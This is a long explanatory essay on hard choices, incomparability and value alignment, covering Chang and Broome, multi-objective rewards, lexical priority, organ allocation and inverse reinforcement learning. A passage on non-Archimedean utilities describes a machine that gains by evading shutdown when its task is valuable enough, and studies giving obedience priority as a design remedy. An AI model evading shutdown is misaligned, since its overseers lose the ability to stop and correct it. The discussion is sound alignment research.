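Chang gives another version of the argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. A legal career starts out clearly worse than a career in philosophy, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. If one career must always be better or the two equal, then law overtakes philosophy at some exact salary. If the two are equal at that salary, fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better. It is hard to believe that a single dollar could take law from worse to better.

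The philosopher John Broome explains hard comparisons as cases of vagueness. It is hard to believe that losing one hair can make a man bald, because "bald" is vague, and Broome thinks "better than" is vague too. He fixes the musical career and lines up legal careers from worst to best. Somewhere in the middle is a zone of legal careers that are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the musical one. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that these careers are better, while Raz and Chang think it is false.

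Broome's argument uses his collapsing principle: if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. Suppose Raz and Chang were right about the zone, and its upper edge were blurred, as the edges of most comparisons are. At that edge it would be false that music is better and not false that law is better. The principle would then imply that law is better, so the edge would not be blurred. Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague. Critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle, which weaken the argument according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other philosophers defend the conclusion because it is simpler. Vagueness is everywhere already, so if it explains these cases, we don't need incomparability or a fourth relation.

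If Broome is right, a person has a family of utility functions, each of which makes "better" precise in an acceptable way. Options that every function ranks the same way have a definite order, and the rest don't. A designer who needs one function could reasonably pick any member of the family, as a lawmaker picks 18 as the age of adulthood. Chang objects that this makes hard choices too easy. If the only problem were that "better" is vague, the student could settle the choice by picking a precise meaning arbitrarily, but the question of what to do would seem as serious as before. That describes how such choices feel, though Broome can reply that vagueness about important things is itself important.

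### The case for a fourth relation

Suppose the small-improvement argument succeeds, so that neither option is better and they aren't equal. Raz would conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang disagrees, and asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither was, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Now imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A slight change in one respect surely can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so if we go back up the line one step at a time, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. They must therefore be related in some way other than better, worse or equal.

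This again has the form of the puzzle about baldness, in which many harmless steps lead to a doubtful conclusion. Chang anticipates the objection and argues that the cases aren't borderline. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that "comparable with" is itself vague, and that Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. This seems a serious problem, since the line of sculptors is the main reason for preferring parity to incomparability.

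Chang also tries to explain parity by the size and direction of differences. Lemon sorbet is much tastier than a saucer of mud, so the difference is large and favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and another helping of the same sorbet is zero. Sorbet and apple pie differ a good deal in taste, but the difference favours neither. Parity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Pie with cream can be on a par with sorbet, and sorbet with plain pie, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie. Numbers can't represent parity, because two numbers are equal if neither is greater.

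Giving each option one number fails whether Raz or Chang is right, but they disagree about how to choose. Raz thinks that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to pick the pear. Chang replies that if wanting the pear matters, it should already have counted in the comparison. On Chang's view, a person whose options are on a par can commit to one. Someone who commits to the financial security of a legal career gives themselves a new reason to become a lawyer. People can also drift into law without committing to anything, as Chang suspects many law students have done.

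### Convictions that fit no ranking

Sartre's student has too few rankings, but people can also have too many. The technologist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes, which show that some sets of attractive moral convictions lead to circular rankings. The example below measures welfare on a scale where anything above 0 is a life worth living.

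| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | the same 10 at 101, and 990 others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Crowded | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

The mixed world seems better than the small one, because the original ten are better off and everyone else has a life worth living. The crowded world seems better than the mixed one, because it has the same number of people, more welfare and perfect equality. But many people would say that the small world, with its ten superb lives, is better than the crowded one, with its thousand lives barely worth living. (Anyone who disagrees can make the crowded world larger and its lives poorer.) No utility function can represent all three judgments, because the first two require the crowded world to have a higher utility than the small one, and the third requires it to have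 a lower one.

Leaving some pairs unranked helps less than one might expect. By transitivity, any two of these convictions imply the reverse of the third, so you must either reject one or suspend judgment on at least two. Eckersley proves a similar result for someone who spreads probabilities over several complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three convictions, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those probabilities must be a third or more. With n convictions in the circle, at least one must be 1/n or more.

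A defender of utility functions can answer that contradictory convictions are a problem for everyone, and that the solution is to give one up. Some utilitarians do accept that the crowded world is best. So, unlike the small-improvement argument, the theorem doesn't show that some pairs of outcomes are unranked. It is more troubling for designers than for philosophers because a system with a single function has to violate at least one conviction that most people hold, and the function wouldn't represent any doubt about doing so. Eckersley therefore recommends building uncertainty or unranked pairs into the objectives of systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives.

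### What an optimiser can't tell apart

Wang argues that current AI agents have no way of noticing a hard choice, and calls this the Identification Problem. The planner in a self-driving car gives each possible path a weighted score for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the one with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and don't claim that the weights are ethically correct. The planner can only rank one path above another or score them as tied, because it gives every path a number.

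Listing the Pareto frontier instead doesn't solve this, because the frontier can contain pairs that people rank easily (Wang's example is preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake) as well as pairs they consider equal. Measuring how undecided a system is doesn't work either, because a system that gives each of two options a 50% chance might lack information or have found an exact tie.

The argument about optimisers is harder to apply to large language models, which can produce text describing a choice as hard and explaining why. Wang replies that they are predicting text in the role of someone deciding, and that no study has shown them distinguishing a hard choice from a tie. But the argument depends on the system maximising a score over its options, which Wang agrees a language model doesn't do. Whether language models can recognise hard choices is therefore a question for experiments,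 and the absence of a study is weak evidence either way.

Wang describes three problems that follow when a system can't identify hard choices, the first of which is blockage. Suppose every ethicist is certain that several ways of weighting fairness against efficiency are acceptable and that none is uniquely correct. A machine that needs one set of weights can't match that view, even though the ethicists all agree.

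The second is untrustworthiness. If Sartre's student had found his decision easy, we would wonder what was wrong with him, and Wang thinks we may reasonably feel the same about a machine that never finds anything hard. This is the least persuasive of the three because, as Wang acknowledges, people have relied on ordinary software for decades without expecting it to hesitate.

The third, unreliability, concerns learning from people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only while deciding. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Developers use the Bradley–Terry model to turn comparisons into scores. If people choose Lisbon half the time, the model gives the two cities equal scores. If Lisbon then comes with a free museum pass worth half a point, the model predicts that about 62%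 will choose it, but people who find the choice hard may still split evenly. Researchers could offer them an extra answer for hard choices, but Wang doubts that most people would reliably separate "hard" from "equal" or "not sure".

As a remedy, Wang suggests giving a machine several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. One juror gives cost 40% of the weight and prefers Barcelona, while the other gives it 60% and prefers Lisbon, so the machine would form no preference.

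| Lisbon's score for cost | Juror with 40% on cost (Lisbon, Barcelona) | Juror with 60% on cost (Lisbon, Barcelona) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.2, 6.8 | 6.8, 6.2 | Hard choice |
| 8.5 | 6.4, 6.8 | 7.1, 6.2 | Hard choice |
| 10 | 7.0, 6.8 | 8.0, 6.2 | Lisbon |

If Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper, the two jurors still disagree, just as Sartre's student remained undecided when one of his options improved slightly. Each juror would give two identical holidays the same score, so the machine could distinguish a tie from a hard choice, where the jurors disagree.

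Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. Somebody would have to decide which weights are acceptable, and that is a value judgment too. A trivial discount could also turn a hard choice into an easy one at the threshold where Lisbon's cost score passes 9.5, because both jurors favour Lisbon above it. An engineer who believed that one set of weights was correct, but didn't know which, could build the same machine. The two designers would disagree about whether more evidence should ever reduce the jury to one juror.

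### Who resolves a hard choice

A machine that detects a hard choice still needs a way to handle it. People often resolve hard choices by rethinking their priorities until they have a preference. Wang argues that no current system can revise its own objectives in that way, because people design its learning process, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Solving it may not be desirable, because a machine that could change its objectives might come to pursue something its owners never wanted, and people may want to keep some decisions for themselves.

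In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that a machine should recognise when options are on a par and ask for human input. The machine could toss a coin if it were merely uncertain, or if the options were incomparable or the question vague. But Chang thinks a coin toss is never appropriate for options on a par, because a person's commitment can make one of them the right choice. A machine might correctly predict what the person would commit to. But according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said in a 2025 talk that the prediction can't replace the commitment, and that a machine that acted on it would drift away from the person's values.

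Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Chang's theory to definitions of fairness. Goodman argues that some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a system can apply it.

Chang's research project at Oxford is trying to turn the idea into software. *The Parity Model*, from the university's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models and concentrates on recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system passes the decision to the hiring committee. Its members say which values matter most in this case, and their answer changes both the result and how the system handles later candidates. The team is also building an app that takes people through the values at stake in their own hard choices.

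Wang criticizes Chang's proposal for not saying which kinds of AI it covers and for assuming that machines should face hard choices because people do. Wang also argues that asking a person is impractical when decisions come quickly, as in automated trading or driving, where a car that kept handing back control would be dangerous. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, but Wang denies that machines respond to reasons at all. Finally, Wang thinks tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona is fine.

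A recruitment committee can spend an afternoon on two candidates, so it avoids the problem of speed. But if its members decide which values matter most after they have seen the candidates, they can choose the values that favour the person they already liked. They could reduce this risk by recording their reasons and applying them to the next pair. The proposal depends very little on whether coin tosses are ever acceptable, because a committee may want to make the decision itself anyway.

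### The reply from everyday risk

Defenders of a single utility function can point out that people often trade supposedly incomparable values. A parent who drives a child to a birthday party accepts a minute risk to the child's life for an afternoon's fun. Regulators put a price on a small reduction in the risk of death, and health services compare treatments by the quality-adjusted years of life they add. If people trade life against something else whenever they take a risk, they seem to have an exchange rate already.

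But as with salary and holidays, a few choices give only a range. If you would pay £100 for a car feature that cuts your risk of death by 1 in 10,000, but wouldn't pay £500, you value preventing one death at between £1 million and £5 million. A pluralist adds that further questions may never narrow the range to one figure. As in the small-improvement argument, you may find that you can't say whether the feature is worth £250, and that you still can't say when the price drops to £240. You will either buy the feature or not, but as with the holiday in Lisbon, your choice doesn't show that you preferred it.

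The reply from risk, like the example of crossing a street for a $10 bill, therefore supports continuity but not completeness. It is a separate question whether a series of trades could lead someone with unranked options into a loss. A pluralist can agree that a transport ministry should choose one figure from the range and keep to it, but would add that another ministry could reasonably have chosen a different one.

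## The case for keeping several values separate

A ministry that must set one price for a life can still consider lives and money separately first. Some researchers think designers of AI systems should likewise keep a separate score for each value for as long as possible. Once the scores are added up, the total doesn't show which value gained and which lost. Much of the argument comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program receives several rewards at each step instead of one. The main objection is to combining scores in a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation.

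### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a government is deciding how to run a national park and scores each plan from 0 to 10, first for wildlife and then for visitors. Closing the park scores (10, 0), opening all of it scores (0, 10), and a permit system scores (4, 4). If wildlife gets a weight of w and visitors get 1 − w, the totals are 10w for closing, 10(1 − w) for opening and 4 for permits. Either w or 1 − w must be at least a half, so closing or opening always totals 5 or more. The permit system therefore never has the highest total, though it is the only plan that scores above 0 for both wildlife and visitors. Raising the weight on wildlife from 49% to 51% changes the choice from opening the whole park to closing it.

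On a graph with wildlife on one axis and visitors on the other, plans with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. As that line slides outwards, the last plan it touches has the highest total. The permits are never that plan, because they lie in a dent behind the straight line that joins the other two plans. All three plans are on the Pareto frontier, but no weights will select a plan in such a dent, which Vamplew and colleagues call a concave region. For any finite set of options, an option has the highest total under some set of positive weights exactly when no random mixture of options does at least as well on average for every value and better for at least one.

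This rule also gives defenders of weighted sums a reply. Tossing a coin between closing and opening the park averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both values. A government with 40 similar parks can get the same average without a coin by closing 20 and opening 20. That gives 200 points on each value, while permits everywhere would give 160. But with only one park, the coin toss always leaves either wildlife or visitors with zero. So the loss is real only if each actual outcome matters, for example because the government can't make up for a bad result somewhere else.

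### Minimums and products

The government could replace the weighted sum with another rule.

| Rule | Closed (10, 0) | Open (0, 10) | Permits (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | Closed or open |
| Smallest score | 0 | 0 | 4 | Permits |
| Product of the scores | 0 | 0 | 16 | Permits |
| Most visitors, with wildlife at 3 or more | 0 | Ruled out | 4 | Permits |
| Wildlife first, visitors to break ties | 10 | 0 | 4 | Closed |

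The smallest score and the product are examples of nonlinear scalarisation:

u = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ) or u = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ.

The minimum counts only the worst score, so it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. It also needs a common unit, because it compares wildlife points directly with visitor points. It ranks (4, 4) above (6, 3), but if the government doubles every visitor score, the plans become (4, 8) and (6, 6) and the order reverses. Doubling every visitor score doesn't change the product's ranking, because every product doubles too, but that ranking depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every score makes the products 200 for closing, 200 for opening and 196 for permits, so the compromise loses. Preferences over gambles don't determine the zero of a utility scale, so anyone who uses the product has to justify a zero on other grounds.

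Rescaling each value before adding can also give the compromise the highest total. The square roots of the scores add up to about 3.2 for closing, 3.2 for opening and 4 for permits. A single utility function can therefore rank permits first, so the example is an argument only against weighted sums of the original scores.

With a nonlinear rule, unlike with a weighted sum, it matters whether the government applies the rule before or after averaging. The coin toss scores 0 if the government takes the minimum for each possible outcome and then averages, but 5 if it averages first and then takes the minimum. Permits score 4, so they beat the toss under the first method but lose to it under the second. The second method breaks the independence axiom, because closing and opening are each worth 0 while a mixture of them is worth 5. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for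 aligned AGI*, point out that a system trained on a single ready-made number can only use the first method. Averaging first makes sense for a bus company that wants good punctuality and low costs over a year, but not for a single park.

### Thresholds

A threshold rule sets a floor for one value and maximises another:

maximise s₂, subject to s₁ ≥ c.

People can debate a floor in public and check whether a system has met it, which is harder with a set of weights. But the rule ignores gains above the floor and rejects options that fall just below it. With a floor of 3 for wildlife, it prefers (3, 5) to (9, 4.9). And if the government raises the floor from 4 to 4.1, the permits no longer qualify, so it has to close the park. Someone also has to decide what to do if no option reaches the floor. In one version, the system improves the first value until it reaches the floor.

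The coin toss averages 5 for wildlife, so it meets a floor of 3, and it scores higher than the permits on visitors. But half the time it leaves wildlife with nothing. A government that wants to protect wildlife has to apply the floor to each outcome rather than to the average, or limit the probability of falling below it.

### Strict priority

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious safety violation in a weighted sum. They call for separate scores and, where a priority is firm, for rules that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh. They also wrote 91 prompts in which values conflict, affected groups disagree or important information is missing, and tested four language models on them. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised the difficulty and dealt with it properly, and another 13.5% did so partly. But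 the test didn't compare models trained on one score with models trained on several, so it doesn't show whether using a single score caused the failures.

Lexical priority is the simplest rule of this kind. It works like alphabetical order: option a is better than option b if

a₁ > b₁, or a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂.

As with safety and cost, no utility function represents this ranking if both values vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu gave this counterexample in 1954. To see why, suppose such a function u exists.

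1. At any wildlife level w, more visitors are better, so u(w, 10) is greater than u(w, 0). Some fraction lies between the two numbers. Pick one and assign it to w.
2. At any higher wildlife level, even an empty park is better than a full park at level w. The numbers for the higher level therefore all lie above those for w, and so does its fraction.
3. Every wildlife level now has a different fraction. But there are infinitely more points on a continuous scale than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

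Debreu also showed that, under quite general conditions, a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if it is continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever one option is better than another, small enough changes to either won't reverse the order. Lexical priority fails this test. A park at (5, 1) is better than one at (5, 0), but lowering its first number even slightly, to 4.999, makes it the worse of the two.

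A large weight can imitate lexical priority if the scores are whole numbers. With visitors scored from 0 to 10, the function 11 × wildlife + visitors ranks all certain outcomes correctly, because one wildlife point outweighs all ten visitor points. The function can fail when outcomes are uncertain. A 1% chance of an extra wildlife point adds only 0.11 to the expected score, which is less than one visitor point, but under true lexical priority that chance would be worth giving up all ten visitor points.

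The main objection to lexical priority, as to an infinite penalty for violating rights, is that even a tiny chance of affecting the top value outweighs everything below it. Suppose one plan scores (6, 9). A second plan bans all visitors and has a one-in-a-million chance of raising wildlife from 6 to 7. Its average wildlife score is 6.000001, so lexical priority favors the ban. The lower values would count only when plans tied exactly on the higher ones, which would hardly ever happen.

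One repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make preferences run in circles. Suppose wildlife scores within 0.06 of each other count as equal, and three plans have wildlife and visitor scores of (6.00, 1), (5.95, 2) and (5.90, 3). The second plan beats the first on visitors, and the third beats the second on visitors. But the first beats the third on wildlife, because their scores there differ by 0.10.

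Another repair is to stop counting the higher value once it is good enough. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for training a language model to propose scientific ideas. A checklist has five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. The paper calls this lexicographic, but if each item scores 0 or 1, the formula can reverse the priorities. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7, while an idea that meets all nine gets 5. Adding 5 to the reward for ideas that meet at least four primary items would prevent this.

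Other researchers use a different kind of utility because real numbers can't express strict priority. Real numbers are Archimedean, so any gain, however small, will exceed any other gain if you repeat it enough times. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) instead use lists of numbers that they compare in order of priority. Their main example is a machine that should shut down when told to. If its utility is the value of its task plus a value for obeying, it gains by evading shutdown when the task is valuable enough. They therefore put obedience on a higher level than the task. This top level depends on the person's instruction, since telling a machine to stay on expresses the opposite preference from telling it to stop.

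Giving obedience priority over a machine's task prevents a valuable task from outweighing an instruction. But a machine that compares plans by their probability of obedience might still neglect its task to guard against a one-in-a-million chance of missing an instruction. Designers could reduce this risk by applying the priority only when an instruction has arrived.

### One reward or several

Silver's group and Vamplew's group disagree about whether a learning system needs more than one reward. Silver and colleagues write that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They treat methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and say such solutions don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also recall that Richard Sutton, one of Silver's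 co-authors, told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution favours one thing, reproduction, but argue that it has produced animals with many separate drives. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Some brain regions may represent different goods on something like a common scale, but the weights change with the animal's condition, as food becomes more valuable to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a single utility function, which can count hunger as part of the situation it evaluates.

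The two groups' positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The system Vamplew and colleagues recommend also turns its list into one number before it acts, using a utility function that represents what the user wants. They want the system to do this itself, after it has learned how each action affects each value. If people's priorities change, the system can then change its behaviour without learning everything again. It can also explain a choice, for instance by reporting that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone.

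Separate scores might also help a system recognise an unfamiliar trade-off. In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could shut down the line or ask someone. If the parrot flies into the machinery, the system has to act at once and report its decision for people to review later.

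Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge, however, that learning about several rewards usually takes more computation than learning about one, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives. Researchers have also spent much less time improving these methods. The single-reward approach has practical problems too if the rule is nonlinear. With a threshold, the system may pass the minimum early and fall below it later, so nobody can calculate its reward until the task is over, and learning from one number at the end is slow.

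### What a step-by-step reward can't express

Skalse and Abate (2024) make part of this dispute more precise in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider a designer who wants to rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. They prove that one scalar Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. It therefore cannot reproduce rankings based on the lowest total, thresholds or lexical priority, except in trivial cases such as when one reward's total is always the smallest.

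The example of the relief program's two villages shows why the minimum fails. Which value to prioritize today depends on which has been satisfied less so far, and a reward based only on today can't reflect that.

In this theorem, "express" means that the reward ranks every policy correctly, including bad ones. If the designer only needs one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, some scalar Markov reward will always suffice. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard, arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. They also note that other training methods can handle many of the rankings that a scalar Markov reward cannot express, for example by directly optimizing a smooth formula that combines the expected totals.

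In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) requires only that rewards separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. The following example has the same structure as Miura's simplest case. A robot can water a plant in the morning, in the evening, both times or not at all, and you want it to water exactly once. Let m be the reward for watering in the morning and e the reward for watering in the evening, with no reward for leaving the plant alone. For morning only and evening only to both be best, m and e must be equal. Watering twice then gives 2m, which must not be more than m, so m can't be positive. Not watering gives 0, so m can't be negative either. Therefore m = 0, and all four policies score the same.

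Two rewards with floors solve the problem. The first gives +1 for each watering and must total at least 1, and the second gives −1 for each watering and must total at least −1. Miura proves that this approach works for any set of acceptable policies, as long as every policy is deterministic and no acceptable policy produces the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. It may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, which could be huge.

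Under Miura's general condition, separate rewards with floors can exclude an unacceptable policy only if that policy isn't equivalent, on average, to a mixture of acceptable ones. Suppose the robot tosses a coin every morning and evening, and waters the plant whenever it gets heads. It waters once a day on average, so it passes both floors, but on half of the days the plant gets either no water or too much. Keeping the values separate doesn't prevent this if the system still judges each value by its average.

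These proofs count against simple rewards more than against utility functions. A utility function that scores the whole day can give 1 for exactly one watering and 0 for anything else. A step-by-step reward can do the same if the robot keeps a record of whether it has already watered the plant. Some of the rankings Skalse and Abate study, such as the minimum of several averages, do conflict with expected utility because they violate independence. A designer who wants one of these rankings has to decide whether the average matters or only seemed to because it was easy to calculate.

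### Giving people the whole frontier

A system can also return the whole Pareto frontier and leave the choice to people, so nobody has to set any weights. The system drops option x if some option y has yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every value i and yⱼ > xⱼ for at least one value j. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that a system could learn the best policy for every possible utility function, show people the results and let them pick.

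The frontier can contain too many plans to be useful. If 1,000 plans have independent random scores on each value, about 7 of them are on the frontier with two values, and about 157 with five. Someone then has to choose a shortlist, and in doing so makes many of the trade-offs for the people who see it. People may also choose badly from a long list, or not have time to choose at all.

The method needs a separate score for each value, and people may find it easier to compare whole options than to supply those scores. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover several scores from such comparisons. In its model, a person can answer that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer when each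 option is far better than the other on some value, and "equal" when they match on every value.

This makes the scores harder to learn. If one car trip is much safer and another is much faster, the likely answer is "incomparable" whichever trip comes first. Halfway between these two orderings, the trips are equally safe and equally fast, and the likely answer is "equal". Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more values, no model with this pattern gives a convex measure of error, in which any local minimum is the lowest point overall. Training may therefore settle on a poor set of scores. They also assume that the designer knows how many values are involved. Someone may also prefer a much safer trip to a much faster one, so the "incomparable" answers don't capture every conflict between values.

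### Livers and self-driving cars

When a donated liver becomes available in the United States, the sickest suitable patient may be far away. Sending the liver there gives that patient a chance, but the longer journey may damage it. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019) reports deaths, transport distance and differences in access separately for each policy. According to Wang, the researchers simulated hundreds of versions of seven distribution schemes, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They plotted the trade-off frontier and left the choice to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen a policy, it ranks the patients for each liver automatically, so nobody has to debate the trade-off while the organ deteriorates.

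The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which develops the allocation rules, has been planning a weighted sum. In *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*, McDermott and Balfour (2024) explain that a single score would replace hard boundaries, such as whether a patient is inside or outside a circle. Patients would get points for medical urgency, blood type, small body size, being a child, travel and several other attributes. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to help rank these attributes.

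The liver committee also planned to use software that predicts the results of thousands of policies. Members would first decide which results they wanted and then look for weights that produce them. In a made-up example, a 10% increase in the weight on urgency reduces deaths and removals from the waiting list by 15% but increases median travel distance by 25%. Members would be comparing specific amounts, which avoids the mistake of weighting pay and holiday in the abstract. OPTN has used a similar score for lungs since March 2023, and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes software for exploring the frontier of such policies.

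Work on the liver plan has also involved thresholds and priorities. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* reports a search for weights that would reduce deaths without increasing the current travel burden. This uses a threshold to choose a weighted sum. At a meeting in May, a group of committee members wanted the most urgent categories at the top of every list, including patients who score 35 or more on the standard urgency scale (OPTN, 2025). This lexical priority between categories avoids the problem of tiny differences within a category, but a patient whose score rises from 34 to 35 overtakes everyone still below 35. In July, OPTN (2025) recorded that the government had told it to pause the work, though not to cancel it.

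*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes a rule with two thresholds. Doctors would give the organ to the patient expected to benefit most, but only if they were confident enough in the predicted difference. They also couldn't pass over someone at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. Lin tested the rule in simulations with US liver data. The thresholds keep tiny predicted gains from determining who gets a liver, but someone still has to choose what risk of death counts as high.

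A self-driving car has to choose a path many times a minute, so it can't show its passengers a frontier to choose from. Its planner has to rely on a weighted sum, which engineers call a cost function. Suppose that when the car overtakes a cyclist, passing close at full speed scores 10 for progress and 0 for safety, staying behind scores 0 and 10, and slowing down to pass with more room scores 4 and 4. As with the park, the planner won't choose the third path under any weights. The other two average 5 and 5, but a close pass still endangers the cyclist. Engineers can fix this case by making the penalty rise steeply as the gap shrinks, which is another way of rescaling a score before adding it.

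Wang notes that much of the engineering research studies how sensitive planners are to their weights and which ranges of weights work across driving conditions. That research can make a car reliable, but it doesn't settle how much risk a cyclist should bear to save a passenger ten seconds. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers are probably not experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for how people use the car. The people who are responsible could compare whole planners before any car goes on sale, using separate figures for cyclist injuries, passenger injuries and journey times.

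## The case for learning values from people

Weights, floors and priorities have to come from people, who find them hard to state. Some AI researchers would rather have a machine infer what people value from what they do, and remain uncertain about the answer. RLHF learns a score from people's comparisons, but the standard method treats that score as though it were correct. One reason for the machine to remain uncertain is that behaviour is weaker evidence about values than it looks. Another is that uncertainty about what someone wants gives the machine a reason to ask them, and to let them switch it off.

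### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that maximises it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell did the reverse, starting from behaviour they assumed was optimal and asking which reward it maximised. They intended this for teaching a machine a skill by showing it an expert, and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

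A machine that only copies an expert's actions is of little use when conditions change. When a road closes, a trainee taxi driver who has memorised another driver's turns is stuck, but one who has worked out that passengers want to arrive quickly and avoid tolls can find another way.

Unfortunately, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Say that Maria walks home through the park every evening instead of along the main road. She may like trees, dislike traffic or want the shorter route. A reward of zero for everything fits too, because it makes every route equally good, and so the park is among the best. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward fits. If a₁ is the action the person takes, the test is

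P(a₁)V ≥ P(a)V for every other action a,

where P(a)V is the average value of the situations that action a leads to. A constant reward makes every situation equally valuable, so the two sides are always equal and the test is passed by default, whatever the person does.

Researchers therefore add a requirement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, lists methods that choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, whose margin is zero. Most later work assumes instead that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so, as the Bradley–Terry model does for pairs of replies.

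Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change how anyone ranks their options, just as it doesn't matter whether a utility scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. Watching Maria in more situations can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. If the park closes and she takes a long, leafy detour, she probably wasn't just looking for the shortest route. But this inference works only if Maria is good at getting what she wants.

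### Wants and habits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people choose well. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the actions, and very different combinations of reward function and planner can produce the same actions.

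Suppose that Maria always takes the stairs at work and never the lift. Here are three accounts of her.

| Account of Maria | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Picks the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs whatever the rewards are |

All three predict that she takes the stairs, but they differ on what would help her. If Maria is rational, a helpful building manager should keep the stairwell open. If she is anti-rational, the manager should lock it so that she has to take the lift she wants. If she only has habits, neither choice matters to her.

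More observation can't show which of these accounts is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the problem remains even then. Asking Maria doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. An anti-rational Maria who wanted the lift would say that she wanted the stairs.

The possible losses are large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that any course of action a machine chooses could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. For example, a machine might have to bring tea or coffee to someone who may value each drink anywhere from −1 to +1. The worst mistake is to bring a drink worth −1 when the other is worth +1, a loss of 2. If the machine chooses by tossing a coin, its average loss in the worst case is 1, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller average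 loss.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work for learning values from people.

1. Every account must reproduce all of Maria's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.
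2. The account on which she has only habits is that description plus a short instruction to ignore rewards. It is therefore about as short as an account can be.
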